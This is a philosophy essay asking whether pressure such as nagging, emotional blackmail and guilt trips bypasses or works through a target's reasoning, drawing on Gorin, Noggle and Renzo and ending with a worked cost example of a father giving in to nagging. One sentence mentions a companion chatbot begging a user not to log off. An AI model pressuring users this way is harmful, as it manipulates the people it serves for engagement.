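# Does Pressure Bypass Rational Agency or Work Through It?

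## The claim that manipulation bypasses reason, and why pressure is a hard case

Manipulation, in the sense that interests philosophers, is a way of steering what another person believes, feels or does. Most writers distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which uses a threat serious enough that the person has no reasonable choice but to comply. According to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), the word has had this psychological sense in English since at least 1828, but philosophical papers on its meaning began to appear only in the 1970s. Much of that work rests on the idea that a manipulator gets around another person's reason instead of appealing to it. This idea fits tricks fairly well but fits pressure badly, even though people commonly call nagging, sulking and guilt trips manipulative.

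The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has already given Tonya his reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten other tactics. He can charm her, exaggerate the merits of his option, make her feel guilty, or stir up some other emotion that makes his option look better than it is. He can persuade her that her friends will reject her, or make her feel bad about herself and present his option as a way to feel better. He can nag. He can make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she refuses. He can also find something she already fears about her plan and make that fear worse. Irving is the influencer, the person who tries to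 change what someone else does, and Tonya is the target.

Several of these tactics are trickery, which works by giving the target a faulty belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false belief about her options, and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement) gives her a false belief about herself. Irving also feeds her fear, which then takes up more of her attention than it should. Other tactics are pressure, which penalizes refusal or makes it unpleasant without reaching coercion. These include nagging, the threat to sulk (emotional blackmail) and the friends' disapproval (peer pressure).

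Some tactics are hard to sort. Charm may fit neither group, since it need not deceive Tonya and does not make her worse off. A guilt trip could go in either, because the guilt may be out of proportion to anything Tonya has done and is also unpleasant. How to classify peer pressure depends largely on where the disapproval comes from. If Tonya's friends would think less of her for refusing anyway, Irving has told her something true and possibly useful. If he has talked them into it, their disapproval is a created cost, meaning a bad consequence of refusing that exists only because the influencer attached it to refusal. Irving's own sulk is the clearest example, since it comes from him and not from anything in Tonya's plan.

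### Where the claim comes from

The usual description of manipulation goes back to Lawrence Stern, who in 1974 called it "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities". In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) called this the dominant view, if any view was dominant, and Cohen still finds it the most popular account of what makes manipulation distinctive. Gorin and Cohen both reject it as a definition.

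Gorin also describes the capacities that make up rational agency. They let people check and revise their beliefs using basic logic, weigh options against their beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in response to new information, and act on their judgement about what they have most reason to do.

The claim that manipulation bypasses reason is attractive partly because manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion. Rational persuasion works by engaging the target's reason, so manipulation presumably works without engaging it. Gorin reconstructs a moral version of this argument: if persuasion is respectable because it engages reason, manipulation must be objectionable because it bypasses reason. Gorin thinks this argument fails, because people can manipulate others using good reasons. Some imaginary cases also fit the claim well. Suppose a message urging viewers to "Drink Coke"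 flashed by too fast for anyone to notice and changed what they bought without their thinking about it. Few people would hesitate to call that manipulation, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power.

However, the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion doesn't show that manipulation bypasses reason. Coercion isn't rational persuasion either, but it can work through the target's deliberation, as when a mugger relies on his victim to reason well about the gun. Whether pressure also works this way depends on what "bypassing" means. Writers have used the word in at least three senses, not counting "subverting", which Stern paired with it.

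| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing, strict sense | The target's deliberation plays no part in producing the action | A controller with a device in Jones's brain fixes what Jones chooses |
| Bypassing, hidden sense | The influence, or the intention behind it, escapes the target's awareness | A patient agrees to an operation because the surgeon spoke of 90% survival and not of 10% deaths, and never notices that the wording moved her |
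| Bypassing, non-rational sense | The influencer puts something that is not a reason for the action into the target's deliberation | A colleague flatters Tonya before asking a favour, and her pleasure at the praise tips the decision |
| Subverting | The influence engages the target's deliberation but makes it work worse | Officials frighten the public before proposing a security law, and frightened voters give safety too much weight |

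### Too narrow or too broad

Almost nothing that people ordinarily do to one another bypasses reason in the strict sense of cutting out deliberation altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that none of Irving's ten tactics does this to Tonya. Pressure can hardly work without deliberation. Irving's threat to sulk moves Tonya only if she understands that refusing will set off the sulk, imagines the week ahead, and compares it with what she wanted to do. Nagging comes slightly closer to bypassing reason in the strict sense because it wears people down, but the target still has to understand the demand and decide to meet it.

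The non-rational sense has the opposite problem, because it covers too much. People dress up for job interviews, though a good suit is poor evidence of what a candidate is like day to day. They smile at the clerk when they want good service. Photographs of diseased lungs may frighten a smoker without telling him anything new. Each case involves influencing someone with something other than a reason, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Cohen extends the point to language. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on how it is said, and listeners pick up the difference without anything that looks like rational assessment. If influence of that sort bypassed reason in the objectionable way, all talk would be manipulation.

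One repair is to count fitting emotions as part of reason. An emotion is fitting when its object warrants both its kind and its strength, as with guilt over a real wrong or fear of a real danger. This gives the right result for the smoking pictures. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, makes a similar point about public warnings against smoking or texting at the wheel, which may aim at "a healthy level of fear" without manipulating anyone. The repair seems correct but incomplete, because it requires us to know which emotions fit which situations, and that is very nearly the question the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer.

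Pressure raises a further difficulty for the non-rational sense. The prospect of Irving's sulk is no evidence that Tonya's plan is bad, but it seems to be a reason against going ahead, because a week of his bad temper is a real drawback and she might be foolish to ignore it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she reaches her decisions. Irving's sulk seems to do the reverse, since it makes one of Tonya's options worse and may leave her way of deciding unchanged.

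### Pressure in plain sight

The hidden sense looks more promising, because it allows the target to keep deliberating as long as she does not notice the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give the best-known version: "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The covert-influence view accounts well for framing, misdirection and gaslighting. It also explains why manipulation seems to damage autonomy, since people cannot reflect critically on an influence they have not noticed.

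Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation is always covert but finds another advantage in it. If the target of an open influence goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If she goes along unwillingly, it starts to look like coercion. This threatens to leave no room for manipulation as a separate category. The view that manipulation is always covert avoids the problem, because secrecy then distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion.

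But people do call open pressure manipulative. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. It does, and she cancels. Janice knows what Mike wants and can hear how he is trying to get it. The same goes for a parent whose child nags for ice cream, or a teenager whose friends jeer at him until he smokes. Nagging would hardly work if the target didn't notice it. Pressure from a companion chatbot, an AI product built for continuing friendship, romance or emotional support, can be just as open. If it sends messages begging a user not to log off, she can see the begging on her screen.

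A defender of the covert-influence view could apply the dilemma to Janice: if she could not withstand the guilt, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she merely changed her mind for a poor reason. Neither description is very convincing. A grown daughter who feels bad about her parents' worry still has a reasonable choice, so she was not coerced. And saying that she changed her mind leaves out Mike's deliberate effort, all weekend, to change it. A writer may reserve the word "manipulation" for hidden influence, but that doesn't change what Mike did or settle whether it was wrong.

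Noggle grants that covert manipulation is probably worse than open manipulation, other things being equal, because people have more trouble resisting what they cannot see. A person can also see pressure clearly but misjudge how strongly it will affect them. They lack self-knowledge in that case, but the pressure is not covert.

A fallback position is that the influence may be visible as long as the intention behind it is hidden. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". This would affect reasoning because a target who mistakes someone's motives has less cause to stop and think about whether to resist. Iago's scheme, for example, depends on Othello taking him for a friend. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, develops a related account for politics,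 which defines manipulators as using methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. One example is calls that falsely tell minority voters that their polling places have closed.

This seems right for the calls to voters, but not for nagging. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager wants and has had every opportunity to scrutinise the request, having already turned it down several times. Appealing to "plausible deniability" instead does not help much. Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be, and notes that even some famous political cases fail the test. In the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, a small child counted flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Writers often cite the advertisement as a model of manipulation, but nobody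 could have doubted that its makers wanted votes against Goldwater.

Noggle adds that people have a motive to hide almost anything others would object to. Car thieves have a motive to hide what they do, for example, but hiding it is not what makes it theft. Cohen argues that manipulation does not require a hidden intention, since some manipulative seduction works even though the target sees what the seducer wants. Many people also keep their intentions to themselves without deceiving anyone, because they have no general duty to announce them, so a hidden intention alone is not much of a sign of manipulation.

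The remaining possibility is that pressure subverts reason, and it is the most serious one. Perhaps Janice's guilt distorted her sense of how dangerous New York is, or of how much she owed her parents. A recent proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as unsettled, is that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. On that account, Tonya still believes that she should stick to her plan but gives in anyway. But she might instead reason without error that the plan is not worth a week of sulking and drop it, and an onlooker could not tell the difference.

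To tell such cases apart, one has to ask whether the target deliberated, whether the pressure gave her a reason to give in (even if only by attaching a penalty to refusal) or just a discomfort she wanted to end, and whether her reasoning got worse. The last question is difficult because giving in to a sulk can be prudent by the target's own lights and still lead her away from what she had most reason to do before the sulking began. If her reasoning did not get worse, it is unclear whether the influencer did anything wrong, since bypassing was meant to explain what is wrong with manipulation as well as to define it. If Tonya reasoned well throughout, the complaint against Irving has to rest on something else, perhaps on the penalty he attached to her refusal, or on his having no right to attach it.

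## Manipulation that works by giving people reasons

Tonya's case mixes the question of whether she reasoned about Irving's sulk with the question of whether he manipulated her. Gorin separates them with cases that involve no pressure. In one, a presidential candidate needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture whenever he promotes his platform, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. If the quotations win him votes, he has plausibly manipulated the voters. But his plan depends on their ability to reason. They would like a president who shares their faith, and they have to infer from the quotations that he does.

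In another of Gorin's cases, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and, after long reflection, has concluded that a life without God would be meaningless and not worth continuing. James wants him to die, so he finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them, accepts them and ends his life. James does nothing to cloud his cousin's thinking, and Jacques acts consistently with what he already believed.

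### Four readings of "bypass or subvert"

Gorin uses these cases against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. "Subvert" could mean several things, because these capacities range from checking one's beliefs to acting on one's own judgement, and an influencer can damage one without damaging the others. Gorin starts with the strictest reading and loosens it step by step, finding a counterexample each time.

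On the strictest reading of "bypass", the target's rational capacities play no part in what she does. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines such a case, in which a dean wants an academic called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists to brainwash her. They implant the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and erase the values that had been holding her back. The candidate who quotes Scripture manipulates people without doing anything like this, so manipulation doesn't have to bypass reasoning.

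Perhaps, though, he spoiled the voters' reasoning even while relying on it. Gorin therefore considers subversion as active interference, where the manipulator produces a state of mind that stops the target's rational capacities from working properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Another example is a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play. Halfway to the theatre, he stirs up his companion's compulsive urge to check the stove. She had thought about it and decided to go, but she turns back without changing her mind about the play.

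But a manipulator can also use a flaw already in the target's mind instead of creating one. Gorin imagines a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment for a condition that does not threaten her life. He expects her to live six months at most, thinks the treatment would be futile and has already decided not to give it. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and refuses a treatment he was never offering. A difference in wording can sway people without putting them in a state where they can't think. That seems to be all Gorin needs, even if one could object that death rates frighten people more than survival rates do and that the doctor is therefore interfering with her mind.

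To cover the doctor's case, Gorin considers the purpose of the rational capacities. On a narrow view, they exist to help people achieve their own ends, given their present beliefs and values. A manipulator subverts these capacities when he changes what someone does through a process that keeps the capacities from serving that purpose. This view fits the doctor's patient, who wants any treatment that might improve her health or extend her life but turned one down because of the doctor's wording. It doesn't fit a severely depressed patient whose doctor uses the same framing effect to help her make a decision that accords with her considered judgement but that she finds hard to make while depressed. The framing does what her own reasoning would otherwise have done, and Gorin thinks this doctor manipulates her patient without doing anything wrong. The narrow view also doesn't fit Jacques, whose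 reasoning led him to the act that his beliefs supported.

On the wide view, the problem in Jacques's case lies in his beliefs. Rational capacities, on this view, exist to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whether or not those reasons figure in their current beliefs and preferences. Jacques was perhaps mistaken to think that a life without God has no meaning, or that an abstract argument could justify his death, and James exploited the mistake. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly held that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin has to widen her view a little to cover James, who never presented God's non-existence as a reason to die but relied on Jacques to treat it as one.

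Gorin's objection to the wide view starts from Mills's own observation that manipulators choose reasons for their effect, not their quality. She noted that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. But then a manipulator who cares only about results will also use good reasons when they work. Gorin gives two examples. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months earning her trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. In the other, a candidate called Green is running only because of global warming but knows she can't win on it. She adopts whatever other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then aggressively pursues emissions cuts that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the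 right ones. The friend and the voters then acted on good reasons, but Gorin thinks the man and Green still manipulated them.

He concludes that manipulation need not bypass or subvert anyone's rational capacities, and that one person can manipulate another using only good reasons and sound arguments. So if manipulation is morally problematic, giving someone a good argument can sometimes be morally problematic too.

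### Whether the cases are manipulation

This argument assumes that the people in Gorin's cases are manipulating, which a defender of the bypassing view could deny. That is easiest to deny in Green's case. Democracies expect politicians to offer policies because voters want them, and a candidate who does so without enthusiasm has not obviously manipulated anyone. It is harder to deny in James's case. A defender could say that James did something terrible but not manipulative, because the wrong lay in trying to bring about a death. That aim is most of what horrifies us, but James also did more than present arguments. He used Jacques's reasoning to get what he wanted, and we ordinarily call that manipulation.

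According to Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), the philosopher Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when its effect on someone's practical reasoning infringes another of that person's rights. She excludes influence that works by "providing additional reasons", which would rule out such cases. James gave Jacques additional reasons, so on this account his offence was something other than manipulation. But Irving's threat to sulk also gives Tonya an additional reason, so the exclusion, taken literally, would clear him too. Anyone who thinks emotional blackmail can be wrongful manipulation therefore needs a better ground for dismissing Gorin's cases than that they involve giving reasons.

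A better defense is that Gorin's manipulators deceive people about their motives. This fits the candidate who quotes Scripture, since the voters think he shares their faith and vote for him partly because of that false belief. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the general point that someone whose rational faculties are engaged may still be deliberating on merely apparent reasons. Gorin can accept this, because he uses the candidate only to show that manipulation can work through reasoning, and he grants that the reasoning may have gone wrong.

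The charge of deception also somewhat weakens the case of the friend who was never told the planned lie. People often take a credible source's word at face value, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that this is unlikely to involve manipulation. But it does make the speaker's honesty important. All the advice the friend received was good, and Gorin argues that she had good reason to trust the man, since he would never get to tell the lie. This shows that she could rely on what he told her, but not that she was right about him. If she came to think of him as an honest friend, she was wrong, because he was planning to lie to her.

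The charge is much weaker in James's case. Jacques may have thought that his cousin was simply interested in theology, but that mistake need not have affected his decision. An argument against God's existence is just as good coming from an heir as from a lecturer with nothing to gain. A defender could answer that Jacques would have stopped listening if he had known what James was hoping for. In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for how manipulative an influence is, and the general idea of testing influence by disclosure is appealing. James's plan would probably have failed if he had announced it. But this places the fault in James's secrecy and leaves Jacques's reasoning as good as it was. Testing by disclosure also doesn't help with Irving, who has already announced his sulk and expects it to work because he announced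 it.

A case of deception may also be a case of manipulation. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, notes that writers disagree about what both words mean, which makes it hard to distinguish the two. Parmer discusses an example of Gibert's in which Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Molly gives Tom true evidence, and he draws an understandable inference from it, yet she seems both to mislead and to manipulate him.

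Some doubtful uses of reasons involve no bad motive. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers someone who argues for a claim he sincerely and justifiably believes, but deliberately leaves out a true piece of counter-evidence because he fears it would mislead his listener. Suppose a doctor recommends a safe vaccine and doesn't mention an alarming statistic that has an innocent explanation. She only wants her patient to believe the truth. If this is manipulation, as Breakey's term "rational manipulation" implies, it is because she controls which reasons the patient gets to weigh.

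### Influence that involves reason

In *Erasmus*, an essay for the award of the Erasmus Prize, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2012) took the opposite view to Gorin's. He argued that influence on someone's decision is not manipulative so long as it involves that person's rationality. Under this clear boundary, much ordinary persuasion is not manipulative, including the efforts of some spin doctors, whom the essay's subtitle describes as sometimes right.

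In *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, Kamphorst and Kalis (2014) replied that the boundary is at best incomplete. Many factors influence a person's rational decisions without her noticing. They affect which reasons she ends up endorsing, and other people can alter some of these factors. For example, Irving might raise the subject when Tonya is tired, or mention the drawbacks of her plan just after she has had bad news. She would still be reasoning, but he would have influenced which considerations struck her as important. Dennett replied in the same volume of the journal, in *Commentary on Kamphorst and Kalis* (2014).

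Their argument refutes the claim that influence is innocent whenever it involves someone's rationality. It can't show by itself which influences are manipulative, because they think factors of this kind are always present, and not every conversation is manipulation. The Scripture-quoting candidate is a clearer counterexample to Dennett. So, in a way, is coercion, since a robber's threat also works through his victim's reasoning and people don't consider it any less wrong for that reason.

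Gorin later proposed a test based on the influencer's method instead of the target's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2018 description of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Someone who tracks reasons offers an argument because he thinks it supports the conclusion, and would withdraw it if he found that it didn't. James offered his arguments because he expected them to lead to Jacques's death. Green's platform likewise followed popularity, and would have changed if opinion had changed. Such influence can occur without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality, which explains how a target can reason faultlessly and still be manipulated. But this description may be too broad. A barrister picks arguments for their effect on the jury and would keep using a weak one that worked, but jurors expect this and few would feel manipulated.

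### Turning someone's agency against itself

*Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo, 2021) explains manipulation by its effect on the target, without assuming that her reasoning stops. Massimo Renzo points out that hitting someone on the head would also prevent her from acting on her reasons, but nobody would call that manipulation. A manipulator needs his target to deliberate. Tom Sawyer's friends decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence because Tom pretends to enjoy the work. On Renzo's account, the manipulator intentionally gives his target apparent reasons that do not match her actual ones. Trying harder to do what she has reason to do then takes her further from it.

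In a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Renzo defines manipulation as intentional interference with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, with the aim of making them fall short. They can fall short by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. In an example of the second kind from his earlier paper, a person persuades a colleague to support anti-discrimination policies, but the colleague does so only to impress the boss. Renzo draws on Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to explain why manipulation is wrong. The manipulator uses the target's capacity to act for reasons, which Kant thought demanded respect, for his own ends.

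On Renzo's view, manipulators impose their own ends even when they mean well. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her into not going back. He is helping her do what she had decided to do, but he is still imposing an end of his own, namely that she achieve her goal. He doesn't leave it to her to decide whether and how to pursue it.

Renzo's account fits the Scripture-quoting candidate well, since the voters' apparent reason for choosing him was not an actual reason. It fits Jacques's case less clearly. James wanted him to act on a bad reason, but Jacques already held the beliefs that made it seem good, and the arguments James added may have been excellent. The account fits worst with the friend who received two months of sound advice, because when she followed it she did what she had reason to do, and for the right reasons. Someone who accepts Renzo's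 account therefore has to say either that the advice was not manipulative or that the manipulation lay in the false picture she formed of her adviser.

The word "reasons" is also ambiguous, which is a more general difficulty that the encyclopedia raises for Gorin's later view as well. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, or of several other kinds, and the account is hard to evaluate until we know which kind a manipulator interferes with. Jacques responded correctly to his subjective reasons, those that followed from his beliefs, but he may have missed his objective ones entirely. Tonya, by contrast, has a prudential reason to give in once Irving threatens to sulk, and she is responding to that reason if she gives in, though her plan is otherwise as good as it was before the threat.

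Renzo (2021) distinguishes changing a person's circumstances, which gives her new reasons, from distorting her perception of the reasons she has. An army that places civilians in front of its soldiers does the first, because it gives the enemy a real reason not to shoot. Renzo confines his account to distorted perception and remarks that human-shield cases count as manipulation only on a broad understanding of the word. Irving's sulk is far less serious but has the same structure, because the bad week he threatens is real. Renzo does list psychological pressure among the means of manipulation, and it can distort perception, as when guilt makes a small obligation look enormous. But if Tonya sees the sulk for exactly what it is, it is unclear whether his account applies to Irving.

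### Choosing under manipulation

In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss questions the common assumption that manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy, roughly the ability to govern one's own life. She argues that manipulation does not take away the target's ability to choose, and usually depends on the target making a choice. She adds that an autonomous person would not necessarily refuse all manipulation, because it is everywhere in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves, and may require, behaviour we could fairly call manipulative.

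Renzo supports the first part with three versions of a case. In the first, Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she decides to kill Clint to save innocent people. In the second, the evidence comes from an optical illusion caused by odd lighting. In the third, Al sincerely and reasonably believes what he tells her. Bianca can't tell these situations apart, and she decides in the same way each time. If the illusion leaves her autonomy intact, it is hard to see how Al's malice could remove it.

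The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out replies for defenders of the link with autonomy. They can define autonomy to include being able to achieve the ends one has chosen. False beliefs damage that ability even when they leave a person's values and ability to reason untouched. This is plausible, but it means that the odd lighting damages Bianca's autonomy as much as Al does, so it doesn't explain her special grievance against Al. Defenders can also say that pressure short of coercion compromises autonomy, but they would need to explain why Irving's sulk does so when a high train fare, which also makes a plan less attractive, presumably doesn't. As for romance, they can answer that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would accept aren't wrongful.

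Renzo instead concedes that Bianca is no less capable of autonomous choice when Al deceives her than when the light does, and that she may be equally responsible for what she does. But Al has wronged her and owes her something for it. If Clint can save himself by harming either Al or Bianca, he should choose Al, because Al has a duty to bear the harm he brought on Bianca. By the same principle, someone who manipulates a customer into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes her the extra money, even though she read the policy, thought about it and signed. Her complaint is about what he did to her, and she doesn't have to prove that she had lost the power to decide.

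The same goes for pressure. Irving can't clear himself by showing that Tonya weighed the sulk carefully, and Mike can't clear himself by pointing out that Janice had all weekend to think about New York. As the religious voters show, people can deliberate and still be manipulated, so the fact that a target deliberated shows neither that she was manipulated nor that she wasn't. Gorin's manipulators mostly hide what they are after, but a nag or a sulker usually makes it plain, so an account of what is wrong with open pressure can't depend on hidden aims.

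## Nagging: giving in to end the discomfort

Nagging is among the most open forms of pressure. Suppose a teenager wants a new phone. Her father has thought it over and decided against it, because her old phone works and he expects a new one to interfere with her sleep and schoolwork. She asks again at dinner, in the car, and while he is trying to read. She doesn't lie or hide what she wants, and after the second evening she has no new arguments. At the end of the week he buys the phone, although he still thinks it's a bad idea.

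He learned nothing about phones from her twentieth request that he hadn't learned from her second, but he knew he was getting out his credit card to end the nagging. It isn't obvious what, if anything, went wrong in him.

Perhaps nothing did, and she simply changed his situation. Noggle illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back and suggest keeping him overnight, and the clinic admits him. Smith has made the police believe that he is a suicide risk. The officer heard the whole plan beforehand, but he no longer has a viable alternative to admitting Smith. The daughter has also changed her father's situation, since his evenings are now unpleasant.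 But he does have an alternative, which is to put up with some more unpleasant evenings, and by his own reckoning that would be better than buying the phone.

### Pressure as a way of inducing mistakes

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) asks why trickery and pressure can both be manipulation when they seem to have little in common. Rudinow (1978) defined manipulators as people who either deceive others or play on some supposed weakness that will leave them unable to resist. That definition covers both cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for them. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against her own judgement, so trickery and pressure are both ways of getting someone to make a mistake.

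The argument for this, as Cohen reports it, begins with two ways Irving could get Tonya to do something she would rather not do. He could reward her enough to make it her best option, as an employer does with a high enough wage, or he could make refusing so bad that complying becomes her least bad option, as a mugger does. Either way, she does well to comply. Manipulative pressure is weaker. Noggle defines it as creating "non-optimalizing incentives" for doing what the influencer wants, which fall short of making it the best choice, or "non-coercive disincentives" for not doing it. A target who weighed these correctly and acted on the result would refuse. So the pressure "can only succeed when the target mistakenly chooses the lesser good", which she does because she overreacts to whatever is pleasant or unpleasant at that moment.

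Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) makes this part of a general theory, the Mistake Account, which holds that all ordinary manipulation, from gaslighting and flattery to nagging and emotional blackmail, works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. A trick puts the mistake into what she believes, feels, wants or attends to. Pressure can leave all of these free of mistakes and still lead her to act against her judgement, which is itself a mistake. This fits the father's case well if we suppose he was right about the phone, because he still knew he was right when he reached the till.

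The theory also separates nagging from mere persistence. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, one tries to influence others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that continuing to offer rational arguments long after the listener has made clear that they are unwelcome is excessive but doesn't seem manipulative. On the Mistake Account, that depends on how the arguments work. If the father comes to accept them, his daughter has persuaded him, but if he buys the phone just to stop the lecture, they have influenced him in the same way whining would.

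The 2020 article describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, but it's doubtful that the daughter is attempting this. She thinks that her father ought to buy the phone and that his refusal is the mistake. Taken literally, the 2020 wording would mean that no nag who believes in her cause is manipulative. The 2025 formula avoids this problem because it describes the influence as operating by introducing a mistake, which it can do whatever she thinks of the merits of her request.

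A more serious problem is that the definition of pressure treats incentives and disincentives differently. It excludes any incentive that makes compliance the best choice, but the only disincentives it excludes are coercive ones, and many penalties make compliance the better option without being coercive. If the father had been only mildly against the phone, the prospect of one more ruined dinner might have given him good reason to give in. Nobody would say that his daughter had left him no reasonable choice, yet the argument that he must have acted akratically would fail. The obvious fix is to require that the penalty, like the incentive, be too weak to make compliance the best choice. But then whether someone has used manipulative pressure depends on how bad the penalty is compared with complying.

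### What refusing costs

In an invented example, buying the phone tonight is worth zero to the father. If he holds out, his daughter's sleep and schoolwork will eventually be worth 60 to him, but tonight's quarrel subtracts 20, and the quarrels still to come before she gives up subtract another 20. Holding out is therefore better by 20.

But a quarrel at the dinner table is more vivid than schoolwork next spring. Suppose the father gives everything after tonight a weight of only 0.4. Refusing is then worth −20 + 0.4 × (60 − 20) = −4, which is less than zero, so he buys the phone. With these numbers, anyone who gives later effects less than half their full weight will do the same.

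Now suppose instead that his daughter is so stubborn that the later quarrels would cost him 60.

| | Later quarrels cost 20 | Later quarrels cost 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refusing, later effects at full weight | −20 + 40 = +20 | −20 + 0 = −20 |
| Value of refusing, later effects at a weight of 0.4 | −20 + 16 = −4 | −20 + 0 = −20 |
| Better choice | Refuse | Buy the phone |
| What a father with a weight of 0.4 does | Buys the phone | Buys the phone |

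Tonight's nagging and the purchase are the same in both versions, but the father makes a mistake in one and is right in the other. On the akrasia account, as repaired above, his daughter has manipulated him only if her later quarrels would have been easy to endure. Those quarrels never happen, because he buys the phone, so it is odd that whether she manipulated him should depend on them. A defender of the account could reply that the same sentence can be true or false depending on facts outside the room, so the same nagging can be manipulative in one case and not in another. That is fair up to a point, but a liar believes that what she is saying is false, whereas the daughter may have no idea how long she would have kept going.

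Nagging can work without a heavy penalty because the quarrel comes as soon as the father refuses, while the benefits of refusing come later. In the morning, the quarrel is still ahead, so he discounts it along with everything else. He values refusing at 0.4 × (60 − 20 − 20) = +8 and goes to work intending to refuse. By dinner, the quarrel counts in full, the value of refusing has fallen to −4, and he gives in. Economists call this pattern present bias.

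The sums so far leave out what the daughter learns. If buying the phone teaches her that nagging works, her father can expect further campaigns over concerts, shoes and bedtimes. Suppose that these are worth −30 to him. Then even with the stubborn daughter, buying the phone comes to −30 and refusing to −20, so he should refuse. The same holds if the later campaigns are worth anything below −20. In the version with milder quarrels, the lesson should be enough to stop even the father who discounts the future, because buying is worth 0.4 × −30 = −12 to him and refusing is worth only −4. If he buys the phone anyway, he has probably not thought about the lesson, or he discounts the future even more heavily. The worst policy is to refuse for a week and then buy the phone, because he goes through a week of quarrels and still teaches her that about a week of nagging works.

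### Three ways of giving in

A weight of 0.4 could describe a father who correctly concludes that he should refuse, but then acts as though the later effects counted for less than he thinks they do. It could also describe a father who has come to believe, at the table, that they count for less. Only the first is akratic, because he acts against his own judgement. Both differ from a father who buys the phone because that is the better choice.

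On the usual understanding, the father acts akratically only if he recognises the conflict as he acts and could have acted otherwise. If the nagging were so relentless that he couldn't hold out, giving in would be more like a breakdown than an act of weakness. When he does act akratically, his deliberation has reached the right answer, so "bypassing" is an awkward word for what happened. He did deliberate, nothing escaped his notice, and the nagging didn't make his thinking worse. But his ability to act on his own judgement failed, and Gorin includes that ability among the capacities that make up rational agency. Giving in is therefore a failure of agency, but one of self-control rather than reasoning.

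The father's judgement may also shift under the strain. On the fifth evening he starts to think that the phone isn't such a bad idea, that her friends all have one, and that he was probably worrying too much about sleep. He buys it with a clear conscience. This isn't akrasia, since he is doing what he now thinks best. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on why he changed his mind. If the nagging made him notice how left out his daughter feels, he has learned something relevant. But if the thought appeals to him only because it would end the quarrel, his reasoning has failed, and this failure is harder to notice than akrasia because he feels no conflict. One test is whether he still holds the new opinion after a weekend without nagging.

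The philosopher Richard Holton would call some fathers of this kind weak-willed even though they aren't akratic. On his view, weakness of will is abandoning one's resolutions too readily, which people can do by changing their minds as well as by acting against their better judgment. This seems to fit how nagging often goes. A father may resolve not to reopen the question and then reopen it by Thursday without ever thinking "I shouldn't be doing this".

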